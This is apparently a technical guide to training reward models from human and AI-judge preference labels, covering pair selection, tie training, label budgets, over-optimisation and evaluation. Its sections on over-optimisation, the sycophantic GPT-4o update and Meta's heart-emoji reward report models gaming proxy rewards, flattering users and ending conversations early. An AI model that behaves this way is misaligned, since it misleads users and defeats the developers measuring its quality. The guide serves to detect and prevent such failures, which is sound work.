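The table shows the Chatbot Arena results, averaged over 17 judges and 15 combinations of human and judge budgets. Regret is in thousandths, and accuracy is agreement with held-out human votes. D-optimal design is a standard method for picking a varied set of informative pairs.

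| Labels added to the starting model | Regret | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human, and judge on uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Human, and judge on random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human, and judge by apparent information | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human, and judge by D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Human, and judge by adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

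The adjusted design has 29% less regret than the matching design that ignores overlap, and 59% less than random choice. These percentages don't show how many labels the method saves. Regret here is measured against another reward model fitted to human votes. On actual votes, the adjusted design beats random choice by just 0.05 percentage points, so a developer may reasonably decide it isn't worth the trouble. Its advantage over the matching design also shrinks as the number of judge labels grows.

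The rule also depends on knowing which features sway the judge. In a simulation where the developer first had to learn this from past data, the adjusted design did worse than the simpler one when the past sample was a quarter or half the size of the new one, equally well when the samples were the same size, and better when the past sample was twice as large. A developer who has just started using a judge should probably choose pairs at random or for variety.

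### When the errors are in a few prompts

A judge that gives bad advice only about drug interactions presents a different problem, because most true labels will be for prompts where nothing is wrong. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a similar case, in which a share $\alpha$ of prompts belongs to a hidden subset. The developer has to find out which of two possible worlds is real, and the worlds differ only in which response is better on that subset. Labels outside the subset carry no information about this, and labels inside it favour one response with a probability that differs from one half by $\varepsilon$.

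If $S$ is the value lost by choosing the policy for the wrong world, then after $n$ queries every method loses at least

$$\frac{S}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

on average in at least one of the two worlds. With a subset of 5% and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is still 11% of $S$ after 200 queries. Suppose now that the developer has a flag that identifies the hidden prompts. Gaikwad shows that the expected loss can fall to $\eta$ after drawing about

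$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{S}{\eta}$$

prompts and taking a majority vote of the labels on the flagged ones.

Both formulas depend on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in roughly the same way, but the second counts every prompt that the developer draws, and only the flagged ones need labels. To cut the expected loss to a tenth of $S$ in the example, the developer draws about 2,300 prompts and labels 115. Without a flag, it would take about 2,300 labels to get 115 inside the subset. The flag therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of $1/\alpha$, or 20 here.

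Gaikwad describes labels that favour the truly better response with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. With two responses, the better one in the first world is the worse one in the second, so the labels have the same distribution in both worlds and no number of them can distinguish the two. The calculation works if the labels on flagged prompts come from the true raters, who favour the better response in either world. Flagging the proxy's blind spot therefore helps only if the developer pays for true labels there.

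Real flags make mistakes. Suppose a flag catches 80% of the prompts in the 5% subset and wrongly flags 10% of the others. About 30% of flagged prompts then belong to the subset, so the developer needs about 390 labels to get 115 useful ones, still far fewer than 2,300. The flag could be a keyword search for drug names, a topic that stood out in the pilot sample, or a classifier trained on the errors found so far. It will miss problems that nobody has thought of, so some of the prompts to label should still be chosen at random. Even a random sample can miss rare problems. If a subset makes up 1% of cases, 300 random prompts have a 5% chance of including none of it.

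### Use ties to teach a model what doesn't matter

Experts sometimes find two responses equally good. Developers often throw such pairs away, but the pairs can show a model which features to ignore.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study features that are correlated with good responses in the training data but don't make them good. They analyse DPO when the reward is a weighted sum of features and reward gaps are small. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with a relevant feature. They prove that such features generically receive some weight even with unlimited data, so more data of the same kind won't solve the problem.

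The generic result does not hold when the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the fitted model can represent everything they care about. In that case the two effects cancel, and the weight on the irrelevant feature goes to zero with enough data. The weight persists if the feature helps predict the recorded winner even after accounting for the relevant features, for instance because the proxy raters like long answers.

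The remedy is tie training, in which the developer adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features and picks the "winner" of each pair by coin toss. The usual DPO loss stays the same. Suppose the model gives the longer response in a tied pair a reward 2 higher than the shorter one. A label for the longer response pushes that gap up with a strength of 0.12, while a label for the shorter one pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. On average, the labels shrink the gap until it reaches zero.

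For one irrelevant feature that is uncorrelated with the relevant ones, the effect is easy to derive. Let $u$ be the feature's weight and $z$ the winner's value minus the loser's. With $\beta = 1$ and a small gap, the loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(uz) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{uz}{2} + \frac{u^2z^2}{8}$$

Let $z$ have mean $\mu$ and mean square $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary pairs. The loss is then lowest at $u = 2\mu/\lambda_0$. In the ties, coin tosses make the mean zero, and the mean square is $\sigma_t^2$. If ties make up a share $t$ of the data, the best weight shrinks to

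$$u_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{(1-t)\,\lambda_0}{(1-t)\,\lambda_0 + t\,\sigma_t^2}\; u$$

while the relevant weights stay the same. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that this fraction is an upper bound for several irrelevant features with equal spread, under a further regularity condition. If ties are a quarter of the data and have five times the mean square difference of ordinary pairs, a length weight of 0.5 falls to 0.19. If the ties differ no more than ordinary pairs do, it falls only to 0.375. So ties shrink a bias without removing it, and the best ones are equal in quality but as different as possible in everything else.

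They tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and lobby size correlated with quality in the training data.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| No correlations | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed correlations | 64.2% | 86.7% |

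In a test with a smaller neural network, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when correlations were reversed. Ties made little visible difference when the dataset was small, because ordinary estimation error was the larger problem. All these tests used artificial data in which the researchers knew which features were irrelevant.

A follow-up study, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), examines which ties to use. A tie has no effect if the model already gives its two responses the same reward. The method therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs and picks the ties with the largest reward gap $m$. If the feature differences follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a gap of 2 helps about twelve times as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

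On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On a task where the researchers inserted emojis into safe and unsafe answers, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage narrowed as the selection grew to include most of the available ties.

These studies made ties by altering a response in a way known not to matter much. With natural responses, a large reward gap may mean that the model is right and the pair isn't a tie. Experts should confirm the pairs before the developer uses them, which is a good use of true labels. If a better proxy checks the pairs instead, the benefit is limited. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the method, a reader and the person who replied agreed that ties chosen by a careful but imperfect standard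 can't take the model beyond that standard, though they can still reduce its reliance on cruder signs of quality.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a stronger variant for a known style bias. In every tied pair, it labels the response with less of the favoured style as the winner, and it weights these pairs so that the average style difference across all the data is zero at the start of training. If three-quarters of the pairs are ordinary, each tied pair gets three times the weight of an ordinary pair. This could remove a bias that random labels would only shrink. But a developer who overestimates the bias could teach the model to dislike the style, which random labels can't do.

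### Spend the budget in stages

A developer can combine these methods without deciding on the total number of labels in advance.

1. Set aside a random sample of true labels for testing, and never train on it. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, 400 test labels measure the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and 1,000 labels bring this down to 1 point.
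2. Spend a few hundred more labels on a random pilot sample that both sources label, and use it to fit a first correction.
3. Buy the rest in batches, mostly where the sources may differ. Good candidates are topics where the pilot sample showed conflict, pairs on which the proxy and the corrected model disagree, and likely ties with a large reward gap. Keep perhaps a fifth of each batch random to catch unexpected errors, and record each pair's chance of selection, since estimates from the chosen pairs will be biased without reweighting.
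4. After each batch, train on a quarter, a half and all of the labels so far, and plot accuracy on the test sample. Stop when the next doubling is likely to gain less than it is worth.

The cost of each extra point of accuracy is a better guide to how many labels to buy than the shape of the accuracy curve. In the EleutherAI experiment, raising spending from $257 to $1,025 added 5 points, and raising it from $1,025 to $4,097 added another 5. The curve hadn't flattened on a logarithmic scale, but the price of a point had risen from about $150 to about $610.

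The curve may flatten because the correction is too simple, even if the developer doesn't yet have enough labels. Before stopping, the developer should try a correction that also takes the prompt as input. If accuracy rises with the same labels, more labels may be worth buying. Checking the same test sample after every batch also makes it easy to pick a model that scored well on it by chance, so the developer should leave part of the sample unused until after choosing the final model.

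## Optimise the model and test whether true quality rose

A reward can predict held-out labels well and still produce a bad model. The held-out pairs usually come from the same model as the training pairs, whereas the optimised model favours the responses that the reward rates highest. Responses that were too rare to affect the measured accuracy can become common after optimisation, especially those the reward overrates.

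### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose that, for one prompt, the reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, an ordinary one 89.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The learned reward model scores the first two correctly but assigns the bad answer a reward of 2. A random pair of answers includes the bad one 0.2% of the time, so this mistake lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

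The table shows the optimal policy for the learned reward as the penalty $\beta$ weakens. The last column is for the optimal policy for the true reward.

| $\beta$ | Bad answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward | True reward of the true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.125 | 97% | 1.97 | −0.93 | 1.00 |

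The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then collapses, a pattern called over-optimisation. A developer who watched only the learned reward would choose the last row.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes judging a reward by the policy it produces as an exponentially weighted prediction problem. Held-out accuracy weights each response by how often the reference policy produces it. Training the policy multiplies that weight by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.25$, this factor is about 3,000 for the bad answer and 1 for the ordinary one.

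*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on a proxy. With $g = r - \tilde r$, as before, the proxy policy is the true policy with each response reweighted by

$$w(y) = \frac{\tilde\pi(y)}{\pi^\dagger(y)} = \frac{e^{-g(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[e^{-g/\beta}]}$$

The average of $w$ under the true policy is 1, and the proxy policy's average reward is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[w\,r]$. The loss is therefore

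$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^\dagger}(r,\, w)$$

(The original formula is an equivalent covariance under the reference policy.) The loss is large when the responses the proxy overrates have low true reward. It can also be negative. If the proxy doubles every reward, it overrates the best answers most. Its policy then moves further from the reference policy, and at $\beta = 1$ it earns 0.45 in the example instead of 0.23.

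The penalty appears in the exponent, so weakening it magnifies errors quickly. Overrating the bad answer by 3 multiplies its weight by 20 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 160,000 when $\beta = 0.25$. The loss in the table grows from 0.007 to 0.05 to 0.59 as $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.25. The growth then slows because the loss can't exceed 2, the gap between the best and worst true rewards.

A small average proxy error does little to guarantee a small loss. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also bounds the loss by the product of the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, the true reward's standard deviation under the same policy, and a factor that can be as large as $e^{2R/\beta}/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward under either model. At $\beta = 1$, the worst-case bound for the example is about 1.6, more than 200 times the actual loss, and at $\beta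 = 0.125$ it is extremely large.

Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but leaves the errors they share. If the models all learned from the same student doctors, who wrongly favoured painkillers for a morning headache, the average score for that advice will still be too high.

A developer can preview these problems before training by asking true raters to compare the corrected reward's best-of-$N$ choice for each prompt with a random response from the reference model. In two experiments, on summaries and on safety, best-of-$N$ came close to the highest reward that any method could reach for a given KL divergence, while DPO and two reinforcement learning methods fell well short. Best-of-$N$ is therefore a good preview of the best results a reward can produce, but it can only reveal mistakes that appear in the samples. The bad answer in the example would appear in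 1.6% of batches of 16 and 63% of batches of 1,000.

### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward gained followed

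$$d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad d\,(a - b\log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

For best-of-$N$, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and then falls. This formula, chosen using data up to best-of-1,000, correctly predicted the results up to best-of-60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

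In these experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-$N$ to reach the same true reward, so the best divergence found with one method can't be used for the other. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, can also over-optimise, even before they finish one pass through the training pairs.

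Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. If the developer has $M$ true comparisons and allows an average divergence of at most $K$, the gain in average reward over the starting model is at most

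$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

One term comes from the limit on how far the policy can move. A policy that stays within $K$ of the starting model can't concentrate enough on the best responses to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other term comes from the limited data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes any other response from an average one, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of that many normal variables is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean.

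Suppose $p = 0.01$. With 1,000 comparisons, the second term limits the gain to $2.5\sigma$, and a divergence above 3.0 nats (about that of best-of-55) doesn't raise the limit. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit is $3.3\sigma$ and the threshold is 5.3 nats (about that of best-of-550). Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate the right divergence. The formula does suggest that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats more divergence.

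Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on $M$. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models trained on those labels picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the relationship is less certain than the finding that returns diminish strongly. The fits were slightly worse when a third of the labels were wrong.

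The bound depends on the number of comparisons labelled by the true standard, so a developer can't substitute the number of biased proxy labels. It shows that the gain stops growing, but not that it falls. In this model, a proxy that gave each response its expected true reward given the data could never be over-optimised on average. The decline probably comes from reward models that are overconfident about unfamiliar responses. The researchers used the true reward to locate each peak, so a developer will need true labels to find it.

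### When an error speeds training up

The table above shows the result of training that reaches the optimum. Real training stops sooner, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect before the optimum is reached. The paper studies policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make a response more probable if it scores above the policy's current average.

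| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| Rates a bad response above the best one | Harmful, because training can end at the bad response |
| Gives a middling reward to a bad response that is more common than the best one | Harmful, because training can stall there |
| Misjudges a response but still puts it below the starting average | Usually benign, unless the response is the best one |
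| Misjudges a response that the starting model hardly ever gives | Benign for a limited amount of training |
| Gives a low reward to a mediocre response that is more common than the best one | Can be beneficial, because training doesn't stall there |

The bad answer in the earlier example is a harmful error of the kind in the first row, even though it is rare. The guarantee that rare errors are benign covers only a fixed amount of training, and an error must be exponentially rarer to qualify as training goes on.

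For a beneficial error, take the true rewards that Shang and colleagues use in a simulation: 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Suppose the starting model gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time, and each of 69 bad answers 1% of the time. The average reward is then −0.44. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of each answer (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) changes at the rate

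$$\pi(y)\,\big[\tilde r(y) - \text{average reward}\big]$$

Training on the true reward raises the best answer's logit at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.37$, about 26 times as fast. The best answer becomes less probable at first. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average reward is −0.98, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.020, and the mediocre answer's falls.

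A policy that has settled on a mediocre answer is slow to switch to a better one. If it starts out giving the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best answer 1% of the time, it reaches an even split after about 270 units of training time with the true reward and 27 with the mistaken one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay has no upper limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks.

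The same effect appeared in a language model learning to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, a model given half the reward for following just one could end up learning only the easier one, while a model rewarded only for following both could learn both. There were exceptions in both directions. A developer shouldn't add errors to try to speed up training, because giving mediocre answers a low reward helps only if the model can find better ones. But two rewards with the same accuracy can produce very different models.

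To test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the gain in true reward, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the standard for true reward. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores the rejected responses below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative, so a developer has to test the trained model.

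### Tests that share the proxy's bias

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports that, before release, its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the users' response.

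Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that the released version stood out among several candidates because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version flattered users and tried too hard to keep conversations going. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own account is more cautious about the cause.

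The user test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well when users judge it, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident. The version OpenAI restored was also an imperfect baseline, because a new model can beat the old one while sharing its faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

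*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which chatbot responses would receive a heart emoji from users. About one in a thousand messages received one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on this reward, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. The researchers then trained models with three different weights on the reward, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested each model on at least a million live prompts.

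| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation, and both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training did increase hearts, but the proxy did harm if the goal was helpfulness as judged by Meta's annotators. This problem was not apparent from the near-perfect correlation because none of the ten earlier models had been trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues found the trade-off by testing several weights, and preferred the lower one.

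### Compare four models

The main test compares models trained in four ways from the same starting point:

1. on the true labels only;
2. on the proxy labels only;
3. on both, pooled without correction;
4. on the corrected labels or reward.

The first model should get every true label used to produce the fourth, including those used to fit the correction. Otherwise the developer would attribute the benefit of the extra true labels to the proxy labels. The developer also needs to tune all four models with equal care.

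The developer should try each recipe at several optimisation strengths, for instance by saving checkpoints during training or using three values of $\beta$. The best strength will differ between recipes, since a more accurate reward can be optimised further before true quality falls. A comparison at a single strength could favour the corrected model because the true-only model is already past its peak quality, or the reverse. They should choose each recipe's best strength on one set of prompts and make the final comparison on another.

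True raters then compare new responses to new prompts without knowing which model wrote each response. If the true standard is not the raters' preferences but something else, such as medical safety, the raters should score that separately. Training can also teach the model to exploit weaknesses in the raters' own judgement.

How many comparisons does this take? Suppose the corrected model would truly win 55% of comparisons with the true-only model. With $n$ comparisons between equally good models, the observed win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, so the usual 5% test calls a winner above $0.5 + 1.96 \times 0.5/\sqrt n$. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true rate must lie 0.842 standard errors above it:

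$$0.55 - \frac{0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{\sqrt n} = 0.5 + \frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt n}$$

This gives $\sqrt n \approx 28$, or 783 comparisons. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same 5% significance level and 80% power in its example of planning a test.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |

These figures leave out ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) notes that leaving them out gives the best case, because ties add no information about which model is better. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, the developer needs about 980 comparisons in total. Each should use a different prompt, since several raters judging the same pair mostly repeat one another. The developer also shouldn't stop collecting comparisons as soon as the result looks significant, unless the statistical method allows for early stopping.

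Comparing the corrected model with the other three at three strengths would take about 7,000 decisive comparisons. A smaller test uses one or two hundred at each strength to find roughly where quality peaks, then uses the full sample only to compare the corrected and true-only models. That comparison shows whether the proxy labels were worth using. An AI judge with residual correction can reduce the number of labels needed, but its errors have to be measured again on the new models' responses, and it should not be the judge whose labels trained them.

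The overall win rate depends on the mix of prompts. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines it as the average of the win rates on individual prompts, weighted by how much each prompt matters. If the corrected model wins 58% of comparisons on nine-tenths of prompts and 30% on the rest, its overall rate is about 55%. A developer relying only on that figure would release a model that is much worse on a tenth of prompts, perhaps those about drug interactions. About 78 of the 783 comparisons would come from that tenth, which is enough to detect a rate of 30% but not one of 45%, so important classes of prompts need their own samples.

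### Signs of negative transfer

Negative transfer has occurred if the corrected model is worse than the true-only model. The other signs in the table are warnings that it may be happening, or may happen with more training.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The true-only model wins at every strength | The proxy labels add more error than information | Drop them, or reduce their weight and test again |
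| The corrected model wins after light training and loses after heavy training | Over-optimisation | Return to the earlier checkpoint and buy true labels on the later model's responses |
| The corrected model loses on one class of prompt | A distinction that the proxy raters miss, or a bias specific to that class | Use the true-only model there until more true labels are available |
| The pooled model beats the corrected one | The correction has fitted noise in a small sample | Use a simpler correction |
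| The corrected and proxy-only models perform alike | The correction is too weak | Try one that also reads the prompt |
| Responses become longer or more alike without winning more often | The reward favours a surface feature | Add tied pairs that differ in that feature |

A single bad training run can produce most of these signs, so it is worth repeating the run with a different random seed before attributing the signs to the labels.

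Some warning signs appear during training, before a full round of human comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring the divergence from the reference policy, the accuracy and calibration of the reward, and the responses with the most extreme rewards. Reading fifty of the highest-scoring responses takes little time and might have revealed Meta's unnecessary goodbyes.

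The developer has to measure calibration on the current model's responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this on tasks with an answer key, checking 25,600 responses from each training run. With the better of two rewards, the average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, and the gap between them stayed steady as the model changed. For preferences, the developer can check the reward's predicted win rate for the new model over the reference model against the win rate from true raters. If the reward predicts 60% at one checkpoint and 75% at the next, while the raters give 58% and 59%, most of the apparent progress is over-optimisation, even though true quality hasn't yet fallen.

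The most direct remedy is to collect true labels on the current model's responses and refit the correction, as in the repair loop described earlier. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If the developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,bd$, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. This estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Fresh labels also don't reduce the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary noise in the reward.

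Replacing the old labels with the new ones can make an accurate checker look useless. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies answers that must meet two requirements, such as the right dose and a clear explanation, with a separate checker for each. Suppose the developer tests the dose checker by how often it scores an answer that meets both requirements above one that fails, counting ties as half. If $q$ is the share of failed answers that have the right dose, a perfect dose checker gets $1 - q/2$ on this test. As the model learns to get doses right, $q$ rises and the perfect checker's result falls, from 0.90 at $q = 0.2$ to 0.52 at $q = 0.96$, which is barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

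In a test on school mathematics problems, an answer-format checker's score on this measure fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the checker was still 99.5% accurate on answers with the wrong format. Another test, on electrocardiogram data, retrained a checker on the improved model's outputs, labelled only by overall success. The checker became worse at catching its target mistakes, and more violations got through. Keeping examples of the old mistakes in the training data prevented this. A developer who refits a length correction should therefore keep the old pairs in which length misled the proxy, even if the current model no longer writes such answers, and test the correction on those pairs separately.
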